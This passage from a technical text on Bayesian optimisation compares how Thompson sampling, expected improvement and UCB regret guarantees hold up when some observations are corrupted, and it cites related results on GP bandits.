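The first result is of little use for a continuous search. If each setting in a grid of 1,000 is treated as a separate option and C̄ = 25, the middle term alone is 25,000. That is more regret than 10,000 evaluations could produce if values lie between 0 and 1. A GP avoids this problem by sharing information between neighbouring settings, but this also spreads errors between them.

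Two other results come close to the GP setting. Kirschner and Krause describe a 2019 version of TS for linear payoffs with a shared bias. It has a proved regret bound and performed well in their own linear tests. Terenin and Negrea use a GP prior in *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning* (2025), and prove regret of order √T against an adversary that chooses a new bounded, smooth function in every round. But their learner sees the whole function after each round, while a Bayesian optimiser sees only one value.

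Regret bounds for TS with a GP and ordinary noise are more common. *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling* (2025) proves one for a search that must also choose among several possible priors. One step of the proof bounds the sum of the noise terms by assuming they are normally distributed, and a single error of unlimited size would break that step.

For EI, the 2011 convergence results and the regret bounds by Wang and colleagues likewise assume clean or normally distributed observations. If EI's incumbent is the best recorded value, one false high can raise it permanently. A guarantee against arbitrarily large false highs would probably need a different incumbent, such as the best posterior mean of a robust surrogate.

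Part of the UCB proofs could also apply to EI and TS, because the bounds on the shift in the posterior mean hold whatever rule chooses the inputs. For TS, the natural next step would be to widen the random draws by the same amount as UCB's confidence bounds, and then prove that the search still tries the best region often enough.
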